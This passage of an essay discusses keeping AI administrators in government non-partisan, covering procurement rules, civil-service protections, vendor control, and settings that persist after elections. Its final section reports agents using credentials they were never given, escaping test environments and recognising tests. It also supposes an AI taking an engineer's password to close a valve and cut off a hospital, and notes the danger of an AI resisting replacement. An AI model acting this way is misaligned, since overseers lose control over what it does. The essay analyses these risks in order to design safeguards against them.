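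The White House budget office explained in December 2025 how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must write both principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. They had until March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report bad answers. An agency may ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The rules allow exceptions for national security. They don't apply to cities, although a city will probably buy the same models.

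The first argument for these rules is that the government, as a customer, can specify what it buys. An agency can specify the brakes on its trucks, and it can also require that a model's grant assessments not reflect its maker's politics. Concern about such bias is reasonable, since some models consistently picked one party's candidates when researchers made them choose in the American midterm races. The exception for visible judgements is also sensible. When a transport department openly tells a model to give extra weight to poor households, the user can see that value, but a vendor that built in the same weight without telling anyone would be setting the department's policy.

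Critics object that somebody has to decide what counts as ideology, and that this decision is itself political. The order's leading example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it lists "systemic racism" among the concepts it means. Suppose an official asks a model why buses are slower in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and the answer cites past discrimination in housing and road building. That may be the most accurate answer, as the first principle requires, but another official, working for the administration that wrote the list, could treat it as a breach of the second principle. A later president could keep the same procedure and list ideas from the right instead.

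The critics are right that every definition of neutrality is political, but that doesn't mean the government should leave the definition to vendors, whose definitions are also political and whom voters can't remove. The disclosure rules are easier to defend than the list of suspect ideas, since administrations of either party could use them to find a hidden slant. Both are limited when applied to infrastructure, because the order mainly covers what models write, and a model that gives balanced answers could still allocate money in a politically slanted way.

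### Who can refuse an order?

Human officials have protections that help them resist partisan orders. In the United States, a career official normally gets her job through open competition. Her agency needs a reason to dismiss her, and she can usually appeal to an independent board. She swears an oath to the Constitution rather than to the president, and federal law protects her from reprisals for refusing an order that would require her to break the law. If a political appointee told her to approve bridges only in districts that voted for the president, she could refuse, report him and probably keep her job.

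Some of these protections are now in dispute. At the end of his first term, Trump created Schedule F, a job category that gave career federal staff who influence policy much weaker protection against dismissal. Biden abolished it, and Trump revived it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career. The government's personnel office completed the rule in February 2026, and it took effect in March. The office expected it to cover about 50,000 posts, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce. Posts move into the category only when the president orders it. Staff whose posts move lose their right to appeal to the independent board, and their own agencies become responsible for protecting them from reprisals. Unions and other groups have challenged the policy in court.

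Supporters argue that voters choose a president to carry out a programme, and that officials who in practice can't be dismissed can quietly block it. They also complain that removing someone for poor work takes too long. Under Trump's order, staff are "not required to personally or politically support the current President", but they must implement the administration's policies faithfully. Wilson similarly wanted officials to show hearty allegiance to the policy of the government they served.

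Opponents reply that a ban on loyalty tests does little without an independent body to enforce it. Suppose an analyst reports that a highway the president has promised would cost more than it is worth. Her boss could dismiss her for obstructing policy, and she might struggle to prove that she was only doing her job. Opponents also fear that "policy-influencing" could come to include scientists and economists, and that a later president of either party could use the category for patronage. Supporters are right that elected leaders must be able to direct policy, but the opponents' point about enforcement seems stronger. A system can let agencies dismiss poor performers faster and still have someone outside the agency check the reason.

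An AI administrator has much weaker versions of these protections:

| | Career official | AI administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Open competition | The buyer can test it first, but the vendor may change it later |
| Security | Dismissal needs a reason, and she can appeal | The operator can replace or retrain it without giving a reason |
| Duty to law | She can refuse an unlawful order, with legal protection | It may refuse if its training leads it to, but someone can change the training |
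| Evidence | She can testify about what her boss asked | It can leave a record, if the operator keeps one |

Developers have tried to supply something like the third protection. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such a refusal could stop a mayor who openly asks for a repair list that punishes opposition districts. It would not help much against the aide who changed $300 to $400, because both figures are lawful and the number doesn't show who authorised it.

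The city should protect the AI administrator's settings from unauthorized changes without making the system itself hard to replace. A council can tolerate an engineer whom it can't easily dismiss because she doesn't control the whole water network and will eventually retire. An AI administrator that resisted replacement could keep a faulty rule in force across the whole city. To protect the settings, the city could require two people from different offices to approve any change to a weight, reject changes that don't match a recorded council vote, and automatically send each change to an outside auditor. The aide would then need an accomplice and would leave evidence, while the council could still change the weight or replace the system at its next meeting.

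### What the vendor decides

Even if a city secures its own settings, the company that supplies the AI still controls many others. Albania's Diella uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). The vendor of a language model chooses its training data, decides what it will refuse to do, and may add instructions that the customer never sees. The vendor also decides when to update or withdraw the model.

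A small change by a vendor can have political effects. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's hidden instructions. Users noticed within hours because the replies were strange. If a similar change had made a planning model slightly favour roads over buses, a city might not have noticed for years.

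Vendors can also restrict what an elected government does. In February 2026 the US Defense Department insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued. The dispute resembles the one between Friedrich and Finer, with a company in place of the official. Many people will be glad that a company could refuse, but its limits depend on its managers and owners, and another vendor may set none. A government that wants such limits to last should put them in law.

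Procurement also passes on choices in less dramatic ways. Brojka warns against contracts that lock a public body into one supplier or leave its data in the supplier's hands. She also points out that a model trained on tenders with hidden corruption will learn to prefer the same winners. Suppose one firm won 60 of a ministry's last 100 road contracts, 40 of them because officials rigged the terms. A model that learns from those contracts what a good bidder looks like will favour that firm even if nobody pays a bribe. Brojka therefore wants the procurement agency to remove suspect tenders from the training data, which is sound advice, though the agency can remove only the cases it knows about.

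A city can recover some control through a contract that requires a fixed version of the model and notice before any update. It can also test each new version on the same 200 past decisions. If 15 of the answers change, engineers can find out why before the new version plans anything. Alternatively, the city could download a model's weights and run its own copy, which no vendor could alter or withdraw. But it would have to secure and maintain that copy itself, and the original developer's training would still shape the answers.

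### When the government changes

Elections test non-partisanship most directly. When a new majority takes over a city, the human staff brief its members, who can ask the chief engineer what she has been doing and why. An AI administrator's settings stay as they were until somebody changes them. The new majority may know about the published weights but not about an instruction, added three years earlier, to treat complaints from the harbour district as urgent.

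Some settings are harder to find than that. Suppose the old council trained the model further on 5,000 of its own decisions, most of which patched pipes instead of replacing them. The new council then raises the value of running water in the objective. An optimizer would change its plan at once, but a language model might keep recommending patches whenever the new instructions were unclear, because it learned the old council's habits in training. This could happen even if the old council didn't intend it.

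A council could deliberately make its priorities expensive to reverse by signing a ten-year contract that charges $500,000 for each change to the objective. Civil services have a similar problem when departing politicians move their allies into permanent jobs. The problem is probably easier to fix with an AI administrator, because the city can require a full inventory of its settings, added training and permissions before every election, and can forbid charges for changing the objective. The new council could then run the same month's work under the old settings and its own to see which streets are treated differently.

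The opposite danger is that everything becomes too easy to change. A new mayor who replaces a human water department has to find hundreds of qualified people, which takes time and attracts attention. She could replace an AI administrator's instructions in an afternoon. When the council has voted for the change, that speed lets a lawful majority govern sooner. But some settings, such as the rule against cutting off homes with dialysis machines, protect people from whoever is in power. The city should keep these in law, where changing them takes a public vote.

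### Does the system stay within its remit?

All these safeguards assume that the system does only what its settings allow. But in 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do, for example by using passwords or files that nobody had given them for the task. Both companies also disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and broken into other computer systems.

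The reports also describe some newer models that overstepped far less often than earlier ones in the same kind of test. But the tests are an imperfect guide to behaviour in real work, partly because models increasingly identify their situation as a possible test. Even a low rate can matter to a city. An agent that exceeded its authority in one task out of 1,000 and carried out 200 tasks a day would cause an incident about every five days on average.

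An AI administrator can overstep its authority without meaning to help any party. If it can't finish a job, it may look for a way around the obstacle. Suppose the council allows only a human engineer to close large valves, and the AI finds her password in an old maintenance file. It could use the password to finish a repair on time and, in doing so, cut off the water to a hospital. It would also have made a decision that the council had deliberately kept from it.

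A written instruction not to close the valve is therefore weak protection. The city should make sure the agent cannot close the valve on its own, by keeping passwords out of its files and requiring the engineer to turn a physical key. The agent should also be able to read its own objective, weights and logs but not change them. An optimizer that only returns a list of streets needs few of these precautions, but each permission a city adds makes them more necessary. An agent that can issue work orders, pay contractors and operate valves needs a person who can stop it at any hour without going through its own software.
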